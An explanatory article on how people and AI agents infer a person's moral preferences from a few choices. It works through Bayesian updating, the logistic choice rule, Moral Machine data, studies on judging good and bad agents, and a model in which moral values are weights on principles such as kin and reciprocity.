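# Learning a person's moral preferences from a few judgments: how people do it and how AI agents might

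## The problem of learning someone's morals from little data

Moral inference means working out another person's moral preferences or character from what that person chooses, says or does. People do it all the time, usually from very little evidence, such as one awkward favour at work or a friend's reaction to two or three news stories. Psychologists study how people do this, and computer scientists have tried to build AI agents with a similar ability, since an agent that acts for someone may have to respect that person's values without first asking hundreds of questions.

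Suppose a woman named Ana answers four questions about a self-driving car with failed brakes. The car can stay on course or swerve, and somebody dies either way. In the first three questions, she chooses between adult pedestrians and the same number of adult passengers, and she saves the pedestrians every time. In the fourth, she saves a girl in the car and lets an elderly pedestrian die. A fifth question asks her to choose between a boy crossing against a red light and two adult passengers. Her earlier answers suggest that she favours pedestrians and perhaps children, which is a reason to expect her to save the boy. But we can't tell from them how much weight she gives to the number of lives saved or to traffic law, both of which favour the passengers. Most readers will still have a guess about whom she will save. The problem is to explain what that guess is based on and how accurate it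 can be.

### Preference, taste, norm and character

A moral preference is how a person ranks outcomes or acts when moral considerations conflict. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews research indicating that people distinguish such preferences from taste fairly easily. They tolerate people whose tastes differ. They treat a convention as binding only where it holds, so driving on the left is wrong in the United States but fine in Britain. A moral conviction feels true everywhere, whatever the authorities think of it. Children as young as 39 months can tell moral wrongs from conventional ones. But people can differ in whether they see the same issue as moral. For example, one person may treat their view of abortion as a personal preference, another may follow church teaching, and a third may hold their view as a moral conviction.

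According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people follow a social norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and to think it right. A moral preference need not depend on other people in this way. If Ana would stop saving pedestrians if she learned that nobody else saved them, her first three answers would reflect a norm. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) uses "moral preferences" more narrowly, to mean the wish to follow one's own internal standards, and contrasts this with caring about how much money other people receive.

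Moral character is different again. It covers whether someone is honest or kind, and whether they act on their own values when doing so means giving something up. Two people can rank outcomes identically but differ greatly in character.

A choice alone does not reveal which of these lies behind it, and the usual mathematics does not distinguish between them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) used essentially the same learning method for moral dilemmas and for films. It asked participants which action is "more ethical or understandable" in the dilemmas and which film they would rather watch, and only these questions marked the first task as moral.

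### From values to choices

Most models of moral choice start from utility, the total value that a person gives an option. In the simplest version, utility is a weighted sum. The modeller describes each option by its features, such as the number of people it saves or whether they are children, and multiplies each feature by a moral weight, a number for how much that feature counts with this person:

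u = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

People are not perfectly consistent, so the model needs a step from utilities to probabilities. The logistic choice rule supplies it. If u₁ is the utility of swerving and u₀ the utility of staying on course, the probability of choosing to swerve is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u₁ − u₀)))

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two utilities. If they are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the option with the higher utility a probability of about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives it about 95%. The relative sizes of the weights therefore represent a person's priorities, and their overall scale represents how consistently the person follows them. Multiplying all of Ana's weights by ten would leave her priorities the same, but she would almost never depart from them.

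### From choices back to values

Moral inference runs this rule backwards, and the standard way to do so is Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior, its beliefs about the person's weights before seeing a judgment, and updates it to a posterior, its beliefs afterwards. For two rival hypotheses, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by how many times more probable the observed choice is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

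Suppose there are only two types of person, equally common. One type spares pedestrians 80% of the time and the other 20%. (In the logistic rule, saving the pedestrians adds about 1.39 units of utility for the first type and subtracts the same amount for the second.) The first type is four times as likely to choose the pedestrians, so each such choice multiplies the odds that a person is of that type by four, provided that the person's answers are independent given their type.

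| Choices for pedestrians, in a row | Odds of the pedestrian-sparing type | Probability of that type | Probability that the next choice spares pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 79.1% |

Three answers are enough to be nearly sure of Ana's type. They improve the forecast of her next choice much less, because even a known pedestrian-sparer makes the opposite choice one time in five.

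The result depends a good deal on the prior. If only one person in a hundred were a pedestrian-sparer, the same three answers would leave the probability at about 39%. The example is also easy mainly because the learner knows beforehand that there are two types and what separates them. When Ana saves the girl in her fourth answer, a learner that knows only these two types has to treat the choice as a slip and lower the odds from 64:1 to 16:1. A human observer would more likely conclude that the girl's age made the difference, but the learner would need a second weight to reach that conclusion.

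### When there are a dozen weights or more

Realistic models need many more than two types of person. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes crash dilemmas with 18 features. Even if each feature's weight could take only two values, for or against, there would be 2¹⁸, or 262,144, types of person. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list, so the learner would need at least 18 answers, even with perfectly chosen questions and perfectly reliable answers. If answers match the person's values only 80% of the time, as in the example with two types, each gives about 28% as much information, measured in bits, as a reliable one, and the minimum rises to about 65. Real weights are continuous, so the learner can only try to get close enough to them.

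Wojtowicz and colleagues also point out that options usually differ in many ways, so a single choice doesn't show which difference led to it. In their example, a student picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that small classes or the liberal arts influenced the choice, not that the student wanted a university earlier in the alphabet. A statistical model that treats all differences alike cannot rule out the alphabetical explanation as implausible. In Ana's fourth dilemma, the girl was younger than the pedestrian, but she was also female and a passenger. Given Ana's first three answers, the girl's age is the natural explanation for the fourth, but the fourth answer alone does not distinguish it from the other two.

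More data does not always solve this problem. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, distinguish predicting a person's answers to further questions of the same kind from recovering the weights behind those answers. With error-free answers, prediction is tractable, and the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Recovering the weights can be infeasible even with error-free answers if the learner cannot choose which pairs the person sees. For example, if every child in the questions is a pedestrian and every pedestrian is a child, no number of answers can separate a concern for children from a concern for pedestrians. The learner may still predict answers to such questions perfectly, but its predictions may fail when a child is in the car.

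Inconsistent answers make learning harder. Under the logistic rule, a person who finds two options almost equal answers nearly at random. Ge and colleagues proved that with such pairs, even predicting the person's answers can, in the worst case, require a number of comparisons that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They also give conditions on the pairs and the noise under which prediction stays feasible. A learner that can choose its questions can also recover the weights efficiently.

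### The Moral Machine

Much of the data used to study this problem comes from the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016 and asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) published the main results in *Nature* as *The Moral Machine experiment*. In one of their sample dilemmas, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills a man, a woman and a boy who are riding in the car.

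The site draws its victims from twenty kinds of character. They are a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, an elderly man and woman, a boy, a girl, a homeless person, a large man and woman, a criminal, male and female executives, athletes and doctors, a dog and a cat. A session consists of 13 scenarios with two options each. As Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement, two scenarios test each of six contrasts (humans against pets, higher against lower social value, women against men, young against old, fit against less fit, more lives against fewer), and the thirteenth is completely random. Within each scenario the site also varies three further things at random:

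- which group dies if the car does nothing;
- whether the choice is between passengers and pedestrians or between two groups of pedestrians;
- whether there is a crossing signal, and whether the pedestrians are obeying it.

Excluding the completely random scenarios, there are about 26 million distinct dilemmas. The site also records how long each answer takes and the respondent's approximate location.

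The final data set holds 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. *Reporting Summary* (Rahwan, 2018), the methods form that accompanied the paper, lists 2.3 million users and 2.86 million completed sessions, so the average is only about 17 decisions per user. In a single session, Ana would see two questions designed to test age and two designed to test gender, and we would have to infer her attitude to jaywalking from whatever crossing signals happened to appear. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form at most 8,192 patterns, far fewer than the 262,144 types in the crude count above. So no method can determine 18 weights from one session's answers alone, and any method that predicts well from so few answers must also use other information. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which uses the same data, avoids this problem by keeping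 only people with 100 to 500 responses, and even 100 responses is nearly eight sessions' worth.

Population averages are little help in learning an individual's preferences. Awad and colleagues found that, on average, respondents strongly preferred sparing the young, whom they saved 49 percentage points more often than the old, but only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers. A weak average can result from strong individual preferences that cancel out, as in the imaginary population of two types, where everybody has a marked preference but the average is exactly even.

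The data also have flaws. The users chose to visit the site, and only 27% of those who gave demographic details were women. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the apparent wish to value some lives above others is a product of the trolley-style format. A learner that fits these choices well may partly be learning how people respond to that format.

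### Kim's question

Richard Kim, in *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*, a 2018 MIT master's thesis, asked how studying human moral learning could help design AI agents that quickly infer the values of the people they deal with. Kim, who also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, proposed three mechanisms, expressed them in two Bayesian models and tested them on Moral Machine data. Abstraction replaces particular characters with shared features such as youth or gender, so the learner can use an answer about a girl to help predict answers about boys. In what Kim calls society-individual dynamics, the learner bases its initial guess about a person on what it knows about that person's group. Response time analysis uses how long a person took to answer as a clue to how close in value they found the two options.

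The 2018 thesis presents this programme as an alternative to deep learning. In their paper of the same year, Kim and colleagues wrote that deep learning often needed millions of human-labelled examples, while people learn from a few noisy ones, though they acknowledged new methods for training on few examples. Language models now adapt to a handful of examples placed in their input, without retraining, but they do not always adapt to the individual. The models tested in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) improved little or not at all after seeing 20 of a respondent's decisions about who should receive a kidney. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted about 82% of that person's further choices when it had to pick one patient or the other.

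Comparing people with machines by the number of examples was always a little unfair to the machines, because it ignores what people have already learned from watching others. Someone who guesses at Ana's values after four answers knows very little about Ana but has spent decades watching other people choose. A language model given the same four answers also starts with plenty of data about people in general, because its training covers a vast amount of writing about what people value and why.

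## What people infer from a few moral choices

Psychologists test how well people infer each other's morals by showing them a stranger's choices one at a time and asking them to predict the next one. The predictions show what the observer believes after each choice, and a modeller can compare them with predictions calculated using Bayes' rule.

### Predicting who will give shocks for money

The psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues built one such task out of an earlier test of people's own choices. In that test, a participant repeatedly chooses between a larger sum of money with more painful electric shocks for an anonymous stranger, and a smaller sum with fewer shocks. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, describe these choices with a single weight, κ, which stands for aversion to harming the other person. If the more harmful option brings Δm more money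 and Δs more shocks, its value relative to the milder option is

V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

and the logistic choice rule turns V into the probability of choosing it. With κ = 0.3, a person breaks even at about 0.43 units of money per extra shock. With κ = 0.7, the break-even price is about 2.33 units, more than five times as high.

In the moral inference task, participants predict such choices instead of making them. In *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (Siegel, Mathys and colleagues, 2018), participants predicted the choices of two agents. The "good" agent required more than five times as much money per shock as the "bad" one. After each prediction, participants saw what the agent had chosen. Every few trials, they also rated the agent's character from "nasty" to "nice" and said how certain they were.

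The model of the observer reuses the formula above. The observer holds a belief about the agent's κ, which consists of a best estimate and a degree of uncertainty, and puts the estimate into the formula to predict the next choice. Once the choice is known, the estimate changes roughly as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + uncertainty × prediction error

Suppose the old estimate is 0.5 and the agent turns out kinder than expected, with a prediction error of 0.4. An observer with an uncertainty of 0.5 raises the estimate to 0.7, while a more confident observer, with an uncertainty of 0.1, raises it only to 0.54. The standard alternative, the Rescorla-Wagner model, multiplies every error by the same constant, so it can't make large updates at first and smaller ones later, which a learner with little data should do.

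The Bayesian model fitted better than the Rescorla-Wagner model. According to Yu and colleagues, it captured 87% of the variance in participants' predictions in the laboratory studies and 76% in the online ones. But the modellers estimated some of the model's settings separately for each participant, so it could fit someone who treats every choice as noisier than it is just as well as it fits an ideal reasoner. The result therefore supports the claim that people update in a Bayesian way, with steps that depend on their uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether they learn as much as they could from each choice.

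Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides (2023), in *Rational inferences about social valuation*, tested that second claim more directly. Their 200 participants watched a partner make only two decisions, each trading the partner's own payoff against the participant's, and then predicted what the partner would do in other trades. The predictions matched those of a Bayesian ideal observer, a model that makes the best statistically possible use of the same two decisions. This is strong evidence that people can learn something useful from very few choices. But the participants had to estimate only one number, how much the partner valued them relative to himself or herself. The shock task also has one unknown weight per agent, whereas the crash dilemmas have 18 features.

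### A few types of people, or many shades?

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, gave observers a somewhat harder problem using binary dictator games, in which one player, the chooser, picks one of two ways to split money or points with another player, who has no say. Their model of the chooser has separate weights for the chooser's own payoff, the other player's payoff, envy (disliking being behind) and guilt (disliking being ahead). It also has exponents that let the effect of an amount grow faster or slower than the amount itself. The modeled observer starts with a bell-shaped belief about each weight and updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule after each choice, as in the pedestrian example but with a fine grid of possible people in place of two types.

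In their first experiment, 83 students watched four computer-controlled characters and predicted their choices. One character was utilitarian and valued both players' payoffs equally. The second was selfish, the third was competitive and wanted the other player to do badly, and the fourth was masochistic and preferred to lose. Stanley and colleagues then tested which model best reproduced the students' predictions. Some models lacked learning or memory, and thousands of others were Bayesian but sorted people into a few types. The score in the table below is higher when students made predictions to which the model gave a low probability, so lower is better.

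| Model of the observer | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| Graded weights, updated after every choice | 5,811 |
| Best of the type models | about 8,470 |
| Graded weights, no learning | 10,684 |
| Only the most recent choice counts | 12,058 |
| Two types, good and evil | 14,640 |
| Familiar types such as altruistic, selfish and competitive | 16,905 |
| The four characters and their exact frequencies known from the start | 17,381 |

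Each student made 160 predictions, so a model that gave every prediction a probability of 50% would have a total penalty of about 9,200. Only the first two models in the table have a lower penalty. The best type model gave the students' actual predictions a geometric average probability of about 53%, compared with about 65% for the graded model.

The students were clearly learning, since the graded model does far worse when its beliefs can't change. The case against types is weaker than it looks in the table. Stanley and colleagues fitted the graded model's starting beliefs to each student, but the three named type models had fixed ones. They also got similar results when they reran the graded model on a coarse grid of 5 by 5 points. With only 25 possible people, that version is arguably a type model with many types. The students seem to have considered many more kinds of person than "good"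 and "evil", but the experiment can't show that they thought in continuous quantities.

In the second experiment, 73 students played against each other, alternating between choosing and predicting. Each of the four payoffs in a game was a random whole number from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible games. This variety helps to distinguish motives that would lead to the same choices in a narrower set of games. For example, a player who turns down a small gain that would give the other player a large one might be spiteful or might just hate being behind, and only the player's choices in other games can show which.

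In simulations, Stanley and colleagues paired 945 artificial Bayesian observers with artificial choosers for 25 rounds of random games. The correlation between the observers' estimates of altruism and the choosers' real altruism rose by only about 0.024 per round, reaching about 0.30 by round 23. Learning depended heavily on the observers' starting beliefs. The third with the vaguest beliefs reached final correlations between 0.79 and 0.91, while the third with the narrowest never learned. A Bayesian observer can therefore learn slowly, either because its prior is too confident or because the choices it sees reveal very little.

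### What makes one choice more telling than another

An observer learns little about altruism from help that also benefits the helper. In the first experiment, both the utilitarian and the selfish character took an option that gave the chooser 2 points and the other player 4. When the chooser had to lose 2 points for the other player to gain 4, the selfish character refused, and of the four characters only the utilitarian and the masochist accepted.

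The same holds for help that requires almost no sacrifice. Suppose Ana's neighbour Ben can drive another neighbour to a hospital appointment. The lift is worth 4 units to the patient. Ben values other people's benefits at 0.8 times his own if he is caring, and at 0.1 times his own if he is fairly indifferent. On one day he is driving past the hospital anyway, so he would lose only 0.2 units by giving the lift. On another he would have to take unpaid leave and would lose 3. If Ana uses the logistic choice rule and starts with even odds that Ben is caring or fairly indifferent, she should conclude the following.

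| What Ben does | Chance if he is caring | Chance if he is indifferent | Probability that he is caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the cheap lift | 95% | 55% | 63% |
| Refuses the cheap lift | 5% | 45% | 10% |
| Gives the costly lift | 55% | 7% | 89% |
| Refuses the costly lift | 45% | 93% | 33% |

The strength of the evidence from a choice depends on how much more likely one kind of person is to make it than the other. Giving help when it is inconvenient is strong evidence of caring, because indifferent people rarely do it. Refusing to help when it is convenient is about equally strong evidence of the opposite, because caring people rarely refuse. The patient gets the same lift on both days, so an observer who looked only at the benefit would miss the difference. Looking only at the benefit could even mislead the observer. If the inconvenient lift were worth only 3.5 units to the patient,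 the probability that Ben cares would still be 87%, well above the 63% when he gives the convenient lift worth 4. *When giving more makes you look worse* makes a similar prediction, in which a Bayesian observer thinks less of the person who gave more.

People do appear to reason this way. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, asked participants to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. "Inverse decision-making" is their term for running a model of choice backwards, as in the calculation about Ben. On such a model, a choice is strong evidence that the chooser likes an item when the chosen option offers little else and the rejected options offer a lot. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's. In another experiment, participants did not expect choosers to maximise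 their utility perfectly, so they too seem to allow for mistakes, as the logistic rule does.

Observers might get similar answers from surface cues, such as how many things the chooser gave up, without any model of how the chooser decides. *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, an earlier paper by Jern, Lucas and Kemp, compared the two accounts directly, and the data favoured inverse decision-making. Both papers concern non-moral preferences for items, so they support the general method more than its use on morals.

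There is also evidence that people can tell in advance which choices will be informative. Quillien (2023) showed participants pairs of dilemmas that another person had faced and asked which of the two decisions they would rather see. On average, they picked the decision that was more informative, according to a Bayesian model, about how much that person valued them. In everyday life, people usually can't arrange such tests, but they can pay attention when an informative choice comes up.

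### Starting from one's own values

Ana knows her own values quite well before she has seen a stranger do anything. Psychologists call the tendency to assume that others share one's views the false-consensus effect. They usually count it as a bias, but it can also be statistically sound. Suppose Ana starts with no idea what share of people would save pedestrians, so every share from 0% to 100% seems equally likely to her. She would save them herself. If she treats herself as one random member of the population, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the next person would do the same at two in three. But once she has watched 100 other people split evenly, her own answer raises her forecast only from 50% to about 50.5%. One's own values are a reasonable prior for someone who knows little about other people, but almost all adults know more than that.

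The evidence broadly fits this. Stanley and colleagues cite an experiment by the economists Engelmann and Strobel in which the effect disappeared when participants had representative information about others and were playing for money. In Stanley and colleagues' own second experiment, each student both chose and predicted, so the researchers could compare the student's own weights with those the student initially expected of others. The correlation was 0.06 for self-interest and 0.03 for altruism, and no correlation for the other weights was significant. With 73 students, the 95% interval around the figure for altruism runs from about −0.20 to 0.26. That rules out strong projection, but a mild version could easily have gone unnoticed.

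The students instead shared a picture of people in general, and it was partly wrong. They correctly expected self-interest to outweigh altruism, but underestimated by how much. They had inequality the wrong way round, expecting choosers to mind being behind (an average weight of 0.20) but not being ahead (−0.04), when the choosers' actual weights averaged 0.02 for being behind and 0.26 for being ahead. A prior can be reasonable, in the sense that it summarises what someone believes about people, and still be a bad guide to the particular people being judged.

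People's own values matter more when they judge others than when they predict what others will do. Yu and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants first made the shock decisions themselves and then judged how blameworthy another person's decisions were. Those who were more averse to hurting others made more extreme judgments of blame, and gave more weight to the pain and less to the profit. So an observer might predict a stranger's behaviour without assuming the stranger shares their values, and still use those values to judge it. An agent that learned morals from people's comments about each other would need to distinguish predictions from judgments of blame.

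People also start from how much they like someone, which is much harder to defend as a prior. Bocian, Myslinska Szarek and colleagues (2022), in *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments*, had 653 Polish participants make facial expressions at a woman on a screen. Participants thought the call was live, but she was a recorded actress. She mimicked some participants' expressions, which made them like her more, and kept a still face for others. On a seven-point scale of moral character, the mimic scored 5.04 and the still-faced woman 3.98. Other participants in each condition also read that she had altered a job sheet to hide being late. They rated her about 1.45 points lower in both conditions, so the gap between conditions stayed at 1.06 points.

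Bocian and colleagues argue that liking acts as a weak prior, which moral information then overrides. A weak prior should fade as evidence comes in, but the effect of liking didn't fade in this comparison, although the gap was smaller (0.59 points) among participants who read that she was honest about lateness. Their third study, with 398 participants, gives the idea more support. In that study, liking depended on whether the target's personal preferences were similar to the participant's. Impressions changed three times as much when news of immoral conduct followed the information about preferences as when it came first, and participants were more certain after the moral news. Moral information had a larger effect than liking throughout. But copying someone's facial expressions is almost no evidence of honesty over job sheets, so it's hard to see what reasonable belief about people would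 produce the effect of liking.

### Second thoughts about bad people

The main finding of the 2018 shock studies was that participants were less certain about the bad agent than about the good one, and revised their opinion of the bad agent more readily when they saw new choices. Siegel and colleagues then ran a version about basketball, in which participants predicted whether players of high or low skill would score enough points in a given time. Participants were equally uncertain about weak and strong players, and revised their beliefs about both equally readily. The asymmetry therefore isn't a general feature of learning about people who are bad at something.

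The shock studies seem to conflict with older research on the "negativity bias". As Bocian and colleagues recount, that research found that immoral acts change an impression more than moral ones do, and suggested that people are slower to give up a bad impression than a good one. The first claim is compatible with the shock studies. Todorov (2018), in *Flexible updating of beliefs in order to forgive*, notes that one immoral act is often enough to make us think badly of somebody, but that we hold this belief less firmly than a good opinion. Ben's refusal to give a lift that would have been little trouble damages his reputation just as drastically. The second claim does conflict with the shock studies. One possible explanation is that participants in the shock task have to keep watching the bad agent, whereas in ordinary life people avoid those they think badly of and so never see the evidence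 that might change their minds.

A later study, *A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* (Siegel, Curwell-Parry and colleagues, 2020), found a weaker asymmetry in untreated patients with this disorder, which often involves unstable relationships and difficulty trusting others. The study gave the task to 106 people without the disorder and 43 patients, of whom 20 were untreated and 23 had completed a group therapy that teaches cooperation. The untreated patients were more certain about the bad agent than the comparison group and slower to change their minds about that agent, but somewhat faster to change their minds about the good one. The treated patients were less certain about the bad agent than the untreated ones and changed their minds about that agent much faster. We can't credit the therapy with this difference, because the study did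 not assign patients to treatment at random, and people who found the therapy unhelpful tended to leave before completing it.

The best model in the 2020 study again let the size of each update depend on the observer's uncertainty. It beat a model in which harmful and helpful choices each had their own fixed influence. So the asymmetry isn't simply a matter of harmful choices counting for more, or for less, than helpful ones.

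*A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* (Story, Smith and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reasonable prior that could account for this. In the model, an observer can see another person as wholly good, wholly bad or somewhere in between, and can also attribute surprising behaviour to circumstances. Healthy participants' data fitted a background belief that other people are good. Somebody with that belief expects the good agent's behaviour, but is unsure whether the bad agent is nasty or a decent person under pressure. The patients' data fitted stronger all-or-nothing views, more evenly balanced between good and bad.

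Such a prior suits the shock task rather well. In several of the studies that Yu and colleagues review, people on average demanded more money to increase a stranger's pain than to increase their own. It would suit the dictator games less well, because a third of choosers in those games put a negative weight on the other player's payoff. The patients' results also suggest that expectations play a role, because untreated patients expected the agents to be nastier before seeing any choices. But expectations can't be the whole explanation, because in earlier work, healthy adults who had been led to expect good or bad behaviour soon set that expectation aside and still learned faster about the agent who turned out bad. The 2020 study replicated this result in its comparison group.

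A different sort of prior could explain why people revise bad impressions quickly. They may believe that bad people are less consistent than good ones. If so, recent behaviour is a better guide to bad people than old behaviour, and quick revision is correct. Siegel and colleagues favour an explanation based on the consequences of misjudging someone. Mistaking a good person for a bad one can end a relationship worth keeping, so it makes sense to stay ready to revise a bad opinion. Strictly speaking, though, that isn't a prior. An ideal Bayesian would believe whatever the evidence supported about Ben and consider the harm of a mistake only when deciding whether to give him another chance.

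## Moral values as weights on abstract principles

In the shock task, an observer learns one number about a stranger and then predicts more choices of the same kind. Everyday predictions often involve new people or situations. Somebody who has seen Ana lend money to her brother may need to guess whether she would lend it to a cousin she has just met. Abstraction, the first of the three mechanisms that Kim proposed, is one way to make such predictions. The learner assumes that Ana's choices follow from the weights she places on a few general principles, such as the importance of family. Once it has estimated the weights, it can apply them to people and situations it has never observed.

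### From selfishness to caring about others

The idea comes from a theory of how children acquire moral values. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, start with a purely selfish person. If Rᵢ is the welfare that person i gets from an outcome, the selfish utility is simply

U⁰ᵢ = Rᵢ

A person who also cares about others has a utility that partly consists of other people's utilities:

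U¹ᵢ = (1 − γᵢ) U⁰ᵢ + γᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ U⁰ⱼ

The sum runs over everyone except i. The number γᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much i cares about other people in general, and αᵢⱼ measures how much i cares about person j in particular. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this utility recursive because one person's utility appears inside another's. The step can be repeated, so that at the next level Ana also cares about Ben's unselfish utility, and therefore about the people Ben cares about.

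The formula puts everything that is good or bad for a person, from pleasure to liberty, on a single scale. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, because people sometimes act as if certain values could not be measured against each other.

### Six principles

So far, the theory needs a separate α for every person Ana might affect. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues derive these numbers from six kinds of relationship. The weights below are invented for Ana and, as in their model, add up to one.

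| Principle | When it applies | Ana's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Self | The person is Ana | 0.40 |
| Kin | The person is a relative | 0.25 |
| In-group | They share a group that their culture treats as morally relevant, such as a nationality or religion | 0.10 |
| All people | Always, for anyone but Ana | 0.05 |
| Direct reciprocity | The two cooperate with each other, as friends and good neighbours do | 0.15 |
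| Indirect reciprocity | Both belong to a wider circle of cooperative people, such as friends of friends | 0.05 |

The weight on self fixes how much Ana cares about others, since γ = 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. Her α for any other person is the sum of the weights on the principles that apply to that person:

αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σₚ wₚ fₚ(i, j)

Here fₚ(i, j) is 1 if principle p applies to the pair and 0 if it doesn't. The extra term φᵢⱼ covers attachments that the principles don't explain, such as love for someone outside the group. If there are no such attachments, Ana's weights have the following consequences.

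| Person | Principles that apply | α | Benefit that justifies giving up 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new cousin | Kin, in-group, all people | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| Ben, who trades favours with her | In-group, all people, direct reciprocity | 0.30 | 2.2 |
| A friend of Ben's | In-group, all people, indirect reciprocity | 0.20 | 3.3 |
| A stranger abroad | All people | 0.05 | 13.3 |

The last column comes from the utility formula. If Ana gives up one unit of welfare, she loses 0.40 units of utility, and each unit that Ben gains adds back 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. When her own welfare isn't at stake, only the α values matter, so she would help the stranger instead of Ben only if the stranger would gain more than six times as much.

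These are break-even points, and a form of the logistic choice rule again turns them into probabilities. Because the weights must add up to one, their overall scale can't represent how consistent Ana's choices are. The rule therefore multiplies the utility difference by a separate number, β, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set to 5 in their simulations. If Ana can give up one unit so that Ben gains three, the utility difference is 0.14, and she has about a 67% chance of doing so.

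### How much the principles save

In a society of 20 people, describing one person's attitudes to the other 19 would normally take 19 numbers. With the principles, it takes six weights, only five of which are free to vary. For the whole society, 120 weights replace 380 separate attitudes. The reduction grows with the size of the society, because a new arrival adds a new attitude for everybody but no new principles. A learner who knows that Ana gives a high weight to kin already has a good idea of how she will treat the cousin.

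Principles also reveal agreement that choices alone don't show. Suppose Ana and Ben both put family first. In a fire, Ana would rescue her brother and Ben would rescue his sister, so a learner that recorded only whom they rescued would infer that they had opposite preferences. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that people in the same culture tend to agree on how much siblings matter, but not on whose siblings matter.

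But to use the weights, the learner has to know the relationships between people. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that it can see who is kin and who belongs to which group, but must infer reciprocal relationships from behaviour. Among 20 people there are 190 pairs who might be trading favours. In the simulations, the learner watched between 500 and 2,000 different decisions. It quickly worked out who belonged to the cooperative circle, but identified individual pairs of cooperators more slowly and less accurately. The unexplained attachments φ also have to be exceptions, because if the learner allowed one for every pair of people, it would again have to estimate 19 separate numbers for Ana.

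The simulated people chose according to the six principles, and the learner knew what the principles were. The simulations therefore show that learning is feasible if real people choose this way, but they can't show whether real people do.

### Features in place of relationships

Kim and colleagues applied the same idea to the Moral Machine. The victims there are strangers to the respondent, so the model uses properties of the victims instead of kinship and reciprocity. It first describes the outcome of a choice as a list of 24 counts, 20 for kinds of character and four for circumstances such as crossing on red. An 18-by-24 matrix of ones and zeros then converts the list into 18 features. For example, if swerving saves two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on red, the list contains a 2 for elderly men and a 1 for elderly women, and the matrix adds these to get a 3 for the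 feature "old". The model then applies the weighted sum and the logistic choice rule as before.

Going from 24 numbers to 18 is a modest reduction, far smaller than in the society of 20, so most of the benefit must come from characters sharing features. Suppose a girl counts as a person, as female and as young, and the learner is equally unsure about all three weights. If it discovers that Ana values a girl 0.9 units more than it expected, its best guess is that each weight is 0.3 higher than it thought. A boy shares two of the three features and a man shares one, so the learner raises its estimate for boys by 0.6 and for men by 0.3. If each character had an independent weight, the learner would have changed only its estimate for girls.

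Kim and colleagues compared two simple models that differed only in this respect, and the one with weights on features predicted answers better. Both models gave all respondents the same weights, so the comparison shows that features help describe a population but is only indirect evidence that they help describe one person.

Sharing features also limits which preferences the model can represent. In this example, being young must add the same value to a girl as to a boy. The model therefore can't represent someone who is more protective of girls than their concern for children and for women would predict.

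### A trade-off worked through

Ana's fifth question was whether to save a boy crossing against a red light or two adult passengers. Suppose for now that somebody with no preference for pedestrians answers it, and has these weights:

- 0.4 for each person saved
- 1.0 for each child saved
- −0.7 for each person saved who is crossing against the signal

The two adults score 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The boy scores 0.4 + 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.7. The difference is 0.1, so under the logistic choice rule this person saves the adults about 52% of the time. Changing one weight at a time gives the other rows of the table.

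| Weights | Two adults | Boy on red | Chance of saving the adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.8 | 0.7 | 52% |
| Child 1.5 instead of 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Signal −0.2 instead of −0.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Each person 0.6 instead of 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 57% |

A stronger concern for children and a more relaxed view of jaywalking have the same effect here. Asking about a boy crossing on green would distinguish them. His chance of being saved would be 75% with the stronger concern for children but 65% with the more relaxed view of jaywalking, the same as with the original weights.

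Ana herself spared pedestrians three times in a row. If that reflects a bonus of 1.39 units for saving pedestrians, the same as for the pedestrian-sparing type in the earlier example, the boy's score rises from 0.7 to 2.09 and she saves him about 78% of the time. Four answers can't establish these weights, but the calculation shows how a preference revealed in her choices among adults can carry over to a question about a boy.

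### Rules that no number of lives outweighs

All of this assumes that moral considerations add up, each contributing a fixed amount regardless of the rest of the case. But some people hold rules that they don't trade off at all. Someone might refuse to steer the car into a person who would otherwise have been safe, however many lives that would save.

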